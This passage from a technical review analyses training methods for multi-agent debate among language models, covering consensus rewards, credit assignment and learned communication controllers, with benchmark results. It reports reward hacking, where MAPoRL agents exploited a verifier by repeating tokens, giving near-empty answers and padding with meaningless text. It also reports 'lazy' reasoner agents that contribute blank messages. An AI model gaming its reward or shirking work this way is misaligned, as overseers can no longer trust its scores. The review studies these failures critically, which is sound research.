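| AMC 2023 | 88.0 | 93.6 | 32 |
| AIME 2024 | 37.9 | 43.4 | 32 |
| AIME 2025 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 32 |

Voting matched debate on MATH500 with fewer than half as many answers. Its lead on the contests may come from using more than three times as many answers as debate. The larger vote also scored higher on average with the smaller models, at 60.2% against 57.7% for debate at 4B and 37.4% against 35.8% at 3B. The 4B model scored higher with debate on AIME 2024, at 36.0% against 34.4%, but that gap is only about half a problem.

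An equal-compute comparison would start with a ten-answer vote by the same trained model, using the same prompt, length limit and answer-extraction script. It should also count the tokens written and read. If a solution takes L tokens, the debate writes 10L tokens, and its five second-round agents read another 25L because each reads five solutions. Reading a token takes some compute, though less than writing one, so a vote with equal compute would include somewhat more than ten answers. Its accuracy would probably fall between the five-answer vote's 56.7% and the larger vote's 65.0%, and could be above or below debate's 61.6%.

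Self-debate training improves voting even without debate at test time. With the same large budget, the 8B model trained this way scored 7.0 points higher than its DAPO version, which scored 58.0%. Much of the method's value may therefore come from producing a better solver.

### Rewarding agreement with the debate

Self-debate training needs problems with known answers. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Debate, Train, Evolve* by using the outcome of a debate as the reference answer. They also trained the model to answer alone, so debate adds computation only during training.

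The agents debate for up to five rounds, stopping once they all agree. If they never agree, a majority vote decides the answer. Each agent is prompted to say what might be wrong with its own answer, name a flaw in two other answers, and add a new reasoning step if it changes its mind. GRPO then trains one model on the same questions. Matching the debate's answer earns 2 points, following the required format earns 0.5, and brevity earns up to 0.5. The trained model replaces its earlier version among the debaters, and the cycle can repeat.

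After one training cycle, six models gained an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, a harder version of a grade-school maths test. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 42.0% to 55.9%. The trained models, answering alone, also beat three-agent debates among the original models by an average of 2.4 points. But Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on the original test. A second cycle added at most 0.8 points, and the smallest model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus.

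This reward does not depend on whether the debate's consensus is correct. When the consensus is wrong, a correct answer can earn at most 1 point, while a properly formatted answer that repeats the error earns more than 2.5.

### How a shared error grows

Suppose the debate settles on a wrong answer, and the model being trained then gives that answer in five of eight attempts, the right answer in two and something else in one. Counting only the reward for the final answer, GRPO gives these advantages:

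| Answer | Reward for consensus | Reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong consensus answer (5 attempts) | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Right answer (2 attempts) | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| Another wrong answer (1 attempt) | −1.29 | −0.58 |

When samples share an error, training on their consensus makes that error more likely and the right answer less likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this effect compounds when the training reward comes from majority votes. The wrong answer becomes more common in the next set of samples, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin and receives more reward.

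In an extreme case from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on its own majority votes, ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of problems whose answer was 1, even as the training reward rose from 1.35 to nearly 2.00.

Voting over more samples does not solve the problem, because if the model favours a wrong answer, that answer becomes more likely to win. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding samples corrects only the errors that occur when a small vote fails to select the model's most likely answer. If there are two possible answers and each sample has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote over 101 samples gives the wrong label about 98% of the time.

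Discarding narrow votes also helps because GRPO otherwise reinforces each matching attempt most strongly when the majority is weak and possibly mistaken. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that an answer shared by a fraction f of the attempts gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). An answer with two votes out of eight gets +1.73, more than twice as much as one with five. The paper proposes rewarding the leading answer only when it is well ahead, although a confident shared error would still qualify.

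### Why wrong labels are often harmless

Even so, training on consensus often works nearly as well as training on checked answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of questions instead of single questions. All the questions in a batch change the same weights, and in the paper's measurements, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while the correct labels push in a shared direction and their effects add up.

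Across five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from checked answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels also left the direction unchanged, but when the same share was flipped by a single rule based on response length, the updates no longer agreed.

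The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they are similar across questions. A model that drifts towards answering "1" to everything makes the same error each time, so its errors accumulate. Debate could also introduce a common error. Srivastava and colleagues found that, with the usual debate prompt, agents preferred the longer of two conflicting explanations even when its logic was weak. If that preference decides many debates, the resulting labels will contain systematic errors.

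The two kinds of update also agree only at a given moment in training. Wilson and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same questions, and the run with checked answers ended with a more accurate majority vote on new problems.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) directly compares training on consensus with training on checked answers. Three copies of a model debate for two rounds, and consensus training then favours the solutions that ended in the majority. With GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.8% in debate on competition maths after training on consensus and 48.6% after training on checked answers. On grade-school maths, training on consensus did slightly better, at 84.2% against 83.2%.

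These models partly learned to finish their responses within the 256-token limit. On grade-school maths, the share of a small Qwen model's responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. Models can learn this skill as well from a wrong consensus as from a right one, which may narrow the gap between the two kinds of label. Samanta and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better reasoning, and the improvements persisted when they removed the limit.

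For a 3B Llama model on grade-school maths, the vote after debate was 73.8% accurate when the training prompt included its peers' solutions and 70.6% accurate when it didn't. For the 8B model, the figures were 83.0% and 81.6%. So practice at reading other answers has some value of its own, even when the labels come from consensus.

### Debate inside one network

Liang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Debaters*, also moved debate into a single model, but they trained it on sampled answers that they had sorted into right and wrong. Each training prompt contains a question and a random selection of the answers sampled for it, and the target response is always correct. In some examples the model has to correct an error, and in others keep a correct answer despite misleading ones. It learns by imitating the target, without any reward.

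The base model's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts two pools of eight small add-on modules, called experts, and two routers that each select four experts for every token. The routers average over the last 16 tokens so that the selection does not change erratically in the middle of an argument.

LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that reads images and text, reached 73.6% accuracy on a science test as a base model, 74.3% with ordinary multi-agent debate and 75.2% with two rounds using the new modules. On MMMU, a college-level test with images, its accuracy was 35.0%, 36.2% and 38.4%, respectively. Liang and colleagues report 3.7 times lower latency than ordinary debate and 87% fewer tokens.

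Training on conflicting answers accounts for part of the gain. In single-round tests, a version trained only on correct answers scored 73.7% on the science test and 36.6% on MMMU, compared with 74.5% and 37.9% for the full mixture. Whether the experts act as debaters is less clear. The training objective rewards correct text and balanced use of the experts but does not assign them opposing roles, and the routers' choices varied partly by school subject.

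The method also made a second model less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 53.1% on MMMU before training. After training, it scored 46.4% in a single round and 49.5% in two rounds. The second round recovered some of the loss, but the original model was still more accurate and needed only one pass.

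## Training several agents together and dividing the credit

Self-debate training scores every answer against a known solution, so it doesn't require dividing credit among agents. Training several agents as a team creates a credit assignment problem, because the team gets one score for its result but each message needs its own advantage.

### One score for everyone

The simplest solution is to give every agent the team's advantage. Suppose two agents attempt a task four times, and the team succeeds only when both write a good message.

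| Attempt | Agent A | Agent B | Team reward | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Good | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | Good | Bad | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Bad | Good | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Bad | Bad | 0 | −0.25 |

In attempt 2, A's good message gets a negative advantage because B's message was bad. The shared score still favors A's good messages on average: over all four attempts, they average +0.25 and its bad ones −0.25. This signal weakens as the team grows. With five agents that each write a good message half the time, a good message by A raises the team's chance of success from zero to just 1 in 16.

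*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of agents together by extending GRPO to joint attempts. The method gives every agent the same advantage, without dividing it by the standard deviation.

The tests covered writing and coding, not debate. In the coding task, one small model writes a helper function while another writes the main function, and neither sees the other's code. On problems that divide naturally into two parts, training raised the team's score on unit tests from 40.1% to 71.2%, compared with 66.7% for a larger single model after fine-tuning. On the standard HumanEval problems, the trained team scored 61.6% and the single model 65.6%. Many of those problems are too small to divide, and a main function could earn the bonus for cooperation by merely wrapping the helper.

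### Rewarding an answer for what follows it

The trainer can score every answer in a debate, which gives more feedback than scoring only the final one. Estornell and colleagues (2024) used this feedback in *ACC-Collab*, an early method for training a generator and a critic as a pair. They steered the agents towards right or wrong answers, estimated how each message changed the chance of a correct result, and trained the agents to prefer the helpful messages.

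Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, instead let agents learn together from their own unsteered debates. Their method, MAPoRL, repeats five steps:

1. The agents hold a cooperative debate, reading all the earlier answers before each new turn.
2. A verifier gives every answer a score from 0 to 1. This is a separate model, trained beforehand to estimate the probability that an answer is correct.
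3. Each answer earns a reward that combines its own score with the whole team's later scores.
4. Optional bonuses reward agents for correcting themselves and for influencing others.
5. The trainer updates all the agents on the same debates.

When all turns have equal weight, the reward in step 3 is

reward = (own score now + team's average score in each later turn) / number of turns counted

In an example by Park and colleagues, the verifier scores three agents' first answers at 0.99, 0.51 and 0.18. The team then averages 0.58 in the second turn and 0.94 in the third. By this formula, the first answers receive rewards of 0.84, 0.68 and 0.57. The later turns add the same 0.51 to each reward, although one agent's message may have helped the team and another's may have misled it. Training can separate their effects only over many debates, as in the shared-score example.

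The bonuses depend more on what each agent did.

| Bonus | An agent gains it when | An agent loses it when |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | It corrects its answer and most others were right | It drops a right answer and most others were right |
| α₀ | It corrects its answer and most others were wrong | It drops a right answer and most others were wrong |
| β₁ | It was right and the majority then becomes right | It was right and the majority then becomes wrong |
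| β₀ | It was wrong and the majority then becomes right | It was wrong and the majority then becomes wrong |

The β₀ bonus is for wrong answers that contain a useful idea. But neither β bonus depends on whether the agent's message changed the majority. An agent can also earn α₁ by copying the majority without examining its reasoning.

Park and colleagues updated the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far one update can move the policy. A second network predicts the reward from the text so far, and this prediction is the baseline for the advantage. Each agent has separate add-on weights for each turn.

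They use a small game to explain why the agents should learn at the same time. In the first of two turns, each agent either explores, which pays c, or gives a conventional answer, which pays a larger amount d. If both explore, each gets 1 in the second turn; otherwise each can get d. Exploring is worthwhile if the partner explores with a probability of at least

(d − c) / (1 − d)

With c = 0.3 and d = 0.5, this threshold is 0.4. An agent training with a frozen partner that explores 30% of the time will therefore learn not to explore. If both agents learn and a small incentive for random choices gradually disappears, the theory predicts that they will settle on exploring whenever the threshold is below one half. The game is set up so that exploring together is beneficial, so it can't show that language models benefit from it.

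### What MAPoRL changed, and what transferred

The main experiments used Microsoft's small Phi-3 model on grade-school maths and on ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Park and colleagues trained the agents in two-agent debates, on the later turns but not the first answers, and tested them in three-agent debates. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Training | First answers | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
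|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | None | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| | On maths | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| | On ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| ANLI | None | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| | On ANLI | 48.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| | On maths | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

On maths, the share of answers that went from right to wrong in the second turn fell from 9.1% to 2.3%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose from 10.2% to 14.3%. When the trained models saw only the question, they scored 60.4% and 61.1%, about the same as the original model's 60.9%. The trained models therefore do better only when they have other answers to read.

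Part of this ability carried over to the other task. Agents trained on ANLI improved on their first maths answers by 4.3 points, about a third of the gain from training on maths. Agents trained on maths improved on their first ANLI answers by 2.5 points, half the gain from training on ANLI but small for a test of 1,200 questions. Both comparisons used short reasoning tasks, the same model and the same debate format.

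Training left the first answers unchanged, so the gain can't come from better first answers. Some of it might come from having more answers, since three agents produce nine over three turns, and Park and colleagues did not compare the debate with a vote over nine answers.

Training the model to imitate good debates didn't work. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on the best 1,280 of 12,800 sampled debates, accuracy fell to 57.8% in the second turn and 52.5% in the third.

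The bonuses had much smaller effects than the basic reward. Setting α₁ to 2 reduced how often an agent dropped a right answer that most others shared, from 5.3% to 2.7% of cases. The influence bonuses shifted the balance between corrected and spoiled majorities by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The agents also learned to exploit the verifier, which judged 91% of maths answers correctly. They repeated tokens, wrote very short answers with little reasoning, and added stray text after the final answer. On ANLI, some wrote meaningless text to reach the minimum length. Park and colleagues added a penalty for most of these tricks and a separate check that the answer contained real reasoning.

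### Learning different roles

Agents that learn from similar rewards may behave alike, which weakens a vote among them. In *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training each agent to develop its own role.

Each agent starts with a role prompt, such as an instruction to stick to its own view. A small network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the role embedding, which changes during training. Another network estimates the value of each agent's action, and a mixing network combines these estimates into a value for the team. The mixing network can't give any agent a negative weight, so a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the team's value.

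The mixing network also divides the credit. If it weights two agents at 0.7 and 0.3 and the team does better than predicted, the update raises the first agent's value 7/3 times as much as the second's. A separate training term encourages differences between the agents by comparing summaries of what each has seen and done.

Three agents debated for two rounds on seven maths datasets, with 100 questions from each. With Llama 2 7B, untrained debate averaged 45.1% and the trained team averaged 49.4%. The trained team averaged 46.1% without the term for role differences and 47.1% without the mixing network. With 700 questions, these differences are suggestive but not conclusive. Li and colleagues report a gain of 18.33 points for Mistral 7B on one dataset, but its average gain over all seven was about 3.8 points.

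These studies compare a trained team with untrained debate, so they don't separate the effect of roles from the effect of training. Untrained debate was also sometimes a weak baseline. On grade-school maths, a single untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.5%, untrained debate lowered this to 72%, and the trained team reached 83.6%.

Another weakness is that the reward measures how closely a response's text matches the correct answer, so a wrong solution with similar wording could earn nearly as much as a right one.

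### When one agent does all the work

A team can also score well while one member contributes almost nothing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found such "lazy agents" in ReMA, where a planner and a reasoner take turns. The planner suggests the next step, and the reasoner is supposed to carry it out. Both roles use the same model with different prompts, and training gives every turn the same advantage, computed from the final result.

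In one example, the agents must count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounts for the repeated L but not the repeated E, so it calculates 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner returns a blank message. The planner then ends the discussion, and the reasoner repeats 2,520. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, which a reasoner could have found by checking the letters.

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence at the start, but the reasoner's influence fell towards zero as ReMA training continued. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Prompts that forbade trivial replies raised accuracy only to 75.6%.

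#### Does turn averaging cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to dividing each attempt's update by its number of turns. This gives each turn in a successful two-turn attempt twice the weight of a turn in a successful four-turn attempt. Since lazy attempts tend to be short, training would favour them.

They add that short attempts also get a smaller penalty when they fail, but their formula implies a larger one, because the division doubles the penalty per turn as well. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, the larger rewards and penalties for short attempts cancel out on average. The division speeds up the growth of laziness only when short attempts already do better than the group's average, so it can't fully explain the laziness.

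Removing the division still helped. When Zhang and colleagues put it back into their full method, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 47.9% on a set of olympiad problems and from 62.5% to 55.0% on AMC 2023.

#### Paying for influence and fresh starts

Dr. MAMR adds two further signals to the advantage. The first rewards a message for influencing the next one. The trainer removes the message from the history and measures how much less likely the next message becomes. It averages this effect over messages with nearly the same meaning, so that one unusual phrasing does not determine the score. The printed formula subtracts the two probabilities in the opposite order, which would penalise influence, so it probably contains a sign error.

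Both useful and misleading messages can influence what comes next, so the reward for the final answer has to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues gave influence a weight of only 0.1 relative to that reward.

The second signal applies when the reasoner restarts, discarding its earlier replies and beginning again from the planner's instructions. A restart earns a reward if removing the old replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The base model rarely restarted on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that GPT-4o helped write.

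Over seven maths tests, the 7B models gave these averages:

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Planner and reasoner, untrained | 50.2 |
| Planner and reasoner, ReMA training | 52.0 |
| Single agent, GRPO training | 55.1 |
| Planner and reasoner, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 |

The team trained with ReMA did worse than a single trained agent, but better credit assignment made the team outperform it. The extra examples of restarts may have contributed to this gain, but a version without restarts still scored 50.6% on the olympiad problems, compared with 48.6% for the single agent. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the team with a vote among several of the single agent's answers, which would have been a more demanding test.

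### Measuring a critic against the generators

In debate, a critic can contribute nothing beyond repeating an answer that was already correct. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried to make critics add something by comparing the critics' success with the generators'.

Three generators trained separately, each on 7,500 maths problems. Three critics then learned to answer each problem again after reading all three trained generators' answers to it. All six agents use the same frozen model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with different add-on weights. A correct answer earns 2 points. A length reward adds at most 0.5 points for a short correct answer and subtracts at most 0.5 for a long answer, whether right or wrong.

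The critic's advantage is its reward minus twice the share of generators that were right:

critic's advantage = 2 × (critic correct − generators' accuracy) + length reward

Here "critic correct" is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong. If one of three generators is right, their accuracy is 1/3. Ignoring length, a correct critic gets 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 4/3, and a wrong one gets 2 × (0 − 1/3) = −2/3. If all three are right, a correct critic gets 0 and a wrong one gets −2.

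| Generators right | Correct critic | Wrong critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | +4/3 | −2/3 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | +2/3 | −4/3 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Pulici and colleagues say that this teaches critics to improve on the generators instead of reproducing a correct answer. The difference between a correct critic's reward and a wrong critic's is always 2. The second column seems to support their explanation because a correct critic gets the most when every generator fails, but a wrong critic also gets the smallest penalty in that case.

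#### Why the baseline leaves the average update unchanged

That constant difference matters because the generators have finished before the critic writes anything. Their accuracy is therefore a fixed number, b, for all of the critic's possible answers to that prompt. In a plain policy gradient, each answer pushes the weights by its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. The average contribution of b follows in three steps:

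1. Weighting each possible answer y by its probability π(y), the contribution is −2b × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y).
2. Since π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y), the sum equals ∇Σ π(y).
3. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

So subtracting the generators' accuracy doesn't change the expected update. For example, if a critic is right half the time and its log-odds of being right are the only adjustable weight, the average update towards a correct answer is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 in every row of the table. With or without the subtraction, the critic learns on average to be correct and brief.

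#### What else could produce a gain

The baseline still affects how noisy the updates are. In the half-right example, a baseline of 0.5 makes right and wrong answers both push by 0.5 in the same direction. If no generator is right, the baseline is 0, so a right answer pushes by 1 and a wrong answer by 0. The average push is the same, but individual updates vary more. Using the generators' accuracy as the baseline could therefore reduce noise on questions where that accuracy is close to the critic's own success rate, and increase noise on other questions.

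The new advantage also changes how much each question counts, because it does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards as standard GRPO does. Suppose all four of a critic's attempts are correct and differ only in length, with evenly spaced length rewards from +0.5 to −0.5. GRPO turns these into advantages from +1.34 to −1.34, so brevity has as much effect as correctness would. With three correct generators, the new formula keeps the advantages between +0.5 and −0.5. Less pressure to be brief on easy questions might improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to correcting the generators.

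Practical training algorithms also limit the size of updates, and these limits work differently for positive and negative advantages. The result for the plain gradient therefore may not hold exactly in training.

An ablation replaced the new advantage with standard GRPO. Average accuracy over five maths tests was 41.1%, compared with 41.9% for the full method. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, so the effect may be zero. The interval comes from repeated tests of the trained systems, so it leaves out variation between training runs.

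Pulici and colleagues rely more on the critics' improvement rate, the share of questions on which critics corrected the generators' consensus. It was 19.6% for MADA-RL and 18.5% for the base model. This rate depends heavily on how many errors the generators leave to correct. Open-RS2, the least accurate system, had the second-highest rate at 19.3%, and the most accurate, DeepScaleR, had the lowest at 16.9%. A better test would give critics trained with standard GRPO the same generator answers, then count the errors they fix and the correct answers they change to wrong ones. The published improvement rates don't include those critics.

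#### Accuracy and cost

MADA-RL raised average accuracy from 39.9% for the base model to 41.9%, with both systems using three generators, three critics and two rounds. Training raised the accuracy of the generators' own answers from 36.1% to 36.7%, so most of the gain came in the second round.

DeepScaleR (44.3%) and STILL-3 (43.1%), two other models built on the same base, scored higher than MADA-RL in the same debate format. Both were trained on more data, and their training updated all 1.78 billion weights, while MADA-RL's updated 110 million. When Pulici and colleagues retrained the two models using a small set of add-on weights, DeepScaleR scored 40.5% and STILL-3 scored 41.3%.

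MADA-RL reduces the compute needed for training but not for inference. Each question requires six model calls and about 33,800 tokens, compared with 30,200 for the base model in the same debate. Pulici and colleagues did not compare it with voting at equal compute.

### Rewarding improvement over earlier turns

The same reasoning about baselines applies to another way of dividing credit, which compares an agent with its own past. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, give an agent a bonus for doing better than its average on earlier turns. If R is the reward for its current answer, Q is its earlier average, and α sets the size of the bonus, the new reward is

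R + α(R − Q) = (1 + α)R − αQ

Because the current answer can't change Q, the bonus multiplies the average update for that answer by 1 + α without changing its direction. The alternative formula, which rewards consistency with earlier success, simplifies to (1 + α)R + α(Q − 1), so it has the same average effect on the current answer.

Yet in the ablation, two Qwen2.5-3B agents debating for two rounds averaged 45.6% accuracy on three maths tests with this kind of bonus and 36.6% without it. The trainer's normalisation, noise in the updates or instability between runs could explain the gap. The bonus could also affect earlier answers if the trainer passes later rewards back to them, since those answers do determine Q.

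The *MARTI* experiments also compare trained debate with voting, which most of this work does not do. With Llama 3.2 3B, trained debate averaged 32.1%, and voting over answers from a separately trained single agent averaged 30.0%. Both methods produced four answers per question, but the debating agents also had to read one another's answers, which takes some extra computation.

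## Learning who speaks, who listens and when to revise

A designer can train a small controller to run the exchange between language models instead of training the models themselves. In each round, the controller can determine which agents write, whose messages they read, and whether an agent should revise or keep its answer.

### What a link costs

A link lets one agent read another's message. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, count n(n − 1) links per round when all n agents read one another and nk when each reads k peers. Five agents therefore have 20 links when fully connected and 10 when each reads two peers.

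Removing half the links saves less than half the tokens, because every agent still has to write. If each message is 500 tokens long, one round of revision costs:

| Pattern | Links | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full connection | 20 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Two peers each | 10 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Two peers each, two agents silent | 6 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |

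A silent agent keeps its previous answer, so it neither reads nor writes.

These figures leave out the question, the instructions and each agent's own earlier answer, so the saving in a real debate is smaller. In *PEAR*, Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran five agents for five rounds. The agents used 36,700 tokens per question when fully connected and 32,300, or 12% fewer, when each had two peers. If token use rises linearly with the number of links, the 20 links in the fully connected debate account for 8,800 of the 36,700 tokens, and the other 27,900 would remain even with no links.

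### Links chosen before the debate

The first learned topologies date from 2024. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTSwarm as learning a single number for each possible link. These numbers do not depend on the question. G-Designer adapts the links to the task. According to *GoAgent* (2026), it encodes the agents and the task as a graph, from which a neural network generates the links. But it bases these links on descriptions of the agents, not on what they write during the debate.

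### Adjusting the links in every round

*RUMAD* (2026) trains a controller that resets the links between agents each round. The main experiments use six agents, two each from Llama 3.1 8B, ChatGLM-4-9B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The agents first answer alone, then debate under the controller's direction, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

The controller's only input is a table with a similarity score for each pair of agents:

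similarity = λ × similarity of reasoning + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answers match, 0 if they differ)

A separate model turns each agent's reasoning into a list of numbers, and comparing two agents' lists measures how similar their reasoning is. If λ is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.8, the pair scores 0.9 when their answers match and 0.4 when they differ.

From this table, the controller gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, and does the same for each agent's own previous answer. The weights control two things:

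1. A message with a weight above 0.40 reaches the agent with the label "critical", above 0.25 with "reference" and above 0.10 with "background". The agent does not receive messages with lower weights.
2. If the weight on an agent's own answer is higher than the average weight on the other agents' messages, the agent stays silent for that round.

Suppose an agent's five incoming links have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, which average 0.22. The agent stays silent if its own answer has a weight of 0.3, but if that weight is 0.1, it reads three messages, each with a different label, and writes a new answer.

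The controller learns through PPO. The reward after each round weights a correct majority at 1.0, a change from a wrong majority to a right one at 1.0, agreement at 0.3, saving tokens at 0.2 and being right early at 0.1, minus a small penalty for using links. At the end of the debate, a correct answer has a weight of 2.0 and agreement has a weight of 0.5. A group that agrees on a wrong answer therefore still receives some reward, though less than a group with a correct majority.

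Training also penalises the controller when the number of active links exceeds a budget. The printed formula counts the links whose weights exceed a threshold. A tiny change in a weight rarely changes that count, so the penalty would usually have a gradient of zero and provide no training signal. The implementation may use a smoother measure.

#### Why the controller cannot read the debate

Some debate systems use a stronger model, such as GPT-4, as a supervisor. The supervisor may be able to answer the question itself and steer the agents towards its answer, so the result partly reflects the supervisor's knowledge. RUMAD's controller receives only similarity scores, so it cannot work out an answer. These scores have the same form for history questions and arithmetic problems, which should help the controller work on new subjects.

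However, the controller cannot distinguish a correct majority from a mistaken one. If four agents answer B and two answer C, the table can be the same whichever answer is right. The controller can learn only general patterns, such as how often a majority of that size is correct.

The controller may also learn to favour particular agents. If each model always occupies the same rows of the table, the controller can learn which rows belong to the most accurate model and give that model's messages more weight. Shuffling the rows between questions would test for this.

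#### Where the savings come from

The table gives accuracy and tokens per question, with the most accurate of the fixed sparse designs in the last column.

| Test | RUMAD, budget of 12 links | RUMAD, budget of 18 links | Full connection | Best sparse design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68%, 11,400 | 68%, 22,500 | 49%, 62,600 | 61%, 33,300 |
| Grade-school maths | 86%, 10,500 | 89%, 17,300 | 88%, 76,900 | 84%, 29,800 |
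| GPQA | 32%, 19,500 | 35%, 33,400 | 30%, 57,800 | 34%, 26,100 |

With the smaller budget, RUMAD used 82% fewer tokens than full connection on MMLU, 86% fewer on grade-school maths and 66% fewer on GPQA. The controller trained only on MMLU questions, so the other two tests measure transfer to new tasks with the same models. The savings transferred well, but accuracy improved much less than on MMLU.

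Fully connected debate was a weak baseline here. Llama alone scored 57.9% on MMLU in the same setting, almost nine points more than the six fully connected agents scored. The main comparison does not include a vote over the six agents' first answers, so it cannot show whether RUMAD's debates do better than such a vote.

Most of the token savings come from letting agents stay silent. A version that chose links but had every agent write in every round used 51,900 tokens on MMLU, about 10,700 fewer than full connection. Allowing silence saved another 40,500.

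RUMAD used 11,400 tokens in total, close to the average of about 10,400 for one of the six rounds with full connection. A fixed rule that ended the debate after one exchange might therefore save almost as many tokens. A smaller group of three agents under a RUMAD controller scored 66.6% on MMLU with only 2,300 tokens.

### Learning when to keep an answer

A controller can also make decisions for one agent instead of the whole group. In *Learning to Deliberate*, Yang and Thomason (2026) give each agent a small policy network that chooses whether to persist with its answer, refine it, or concede and adopt a peer's solution.

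The network receives a summary of the agent's answer, reasoning steps and stated confidence. The summary also includes a verdict from the same language model, which checks the reasoning in a separate step. The network receives the other agents' summaries too, but not their full arguments.

The reward has two parts:

own improvement = correct after the action − correct before it

effect on the group = group correct with this agent − group correct without it

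Each term is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. An agent that fixes its own error and makes the group's answer correct earns 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that abandons a correct answer loses 1, and loses another 1 if its vote makes the group's answer wrong.

The network first learned to imitate actions based on known solutions. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on stored debates, with rank-based advantages to stabilize training. Persisting always scores 0 on the first part of the reward because the answer stays the same, so revising is worthwhile on that part only when it is more likely to fix an error than to create one. This may explain why the share of "persist" actions rose from 19.1% to 78.8% during reinforcement learning.

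With three Llama 3.1 8B agents and three rounds, Yang and Thomason's method averaged 55.4% on six tests of maths, general knowledge and coding. Ordinary debate averaged 52.0%, GPTSwarm 51.1% and a vote over one model's answers 49.1%. Yang and Thomason report a gain of 4 to 5 points. In their results, the gain is 3.4 points over ordinary debate, the strongest baseline, and 4.2 points over the average of the six multi-agent baselines.

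The method also used 30% fewer tokens than ordinary debate, but its accuracy advantage depended heavily on the model. On grade-school maths, a 3B Llama model scored 80.5% with the method and 76.2% with debate. The larger of two Qwen models improved only from 93.6% with debate to 94.5%. Yang and Thomason show that voting alone reached 93.3% for that Qwen model.

### Choosing peers to limit conformity

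An agent in the minority may give up a correct answer just because most of its peers disagree. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains two controllers to limit this conformity while keeping the language models frozen. One selects which peers each agent reads. The other sets the agent's temperature and top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. These settings change how varied the agent's output is without telling it what to argue.

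The selecting controller receives similarity scores for the agents' conclusions and reasoning. It also receives an uncertainty score for each agent:

uncertainty = n / (n + total similarity to peers)

In a group of three, an agent with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to its peers has an uncertainty score of 3 / (3 + 1.4) = 0.68. If all three agents give identical responses, each agent's score is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60, even when they share the same error. As with RUMAD, the input measures agreement, not correctness.

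The controllers earn a reward only at the end of the debate, for a correct answer. They learn together, with the trainer updating the peer selector first and then adjusting the second controller to the selector's new choices. One pair trained on grade-school maths and another on school science questions. With Qwen3-8B agents, the averages over four maths tests and four question-answering tests were:

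| Method | Maths accuracy (%) | Maths tokens | Questions accuracy (%) | Questions tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the debaters' first answers | 65.2 | 4,500 | 68.2 | 3,000 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 66.6 | 23,700 | 66.9 | 11,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3 | 33,500 | 65.5 | 24,300 |
| Both controllers | 72.3 | 10,900 | 73.7 | 7,600 |

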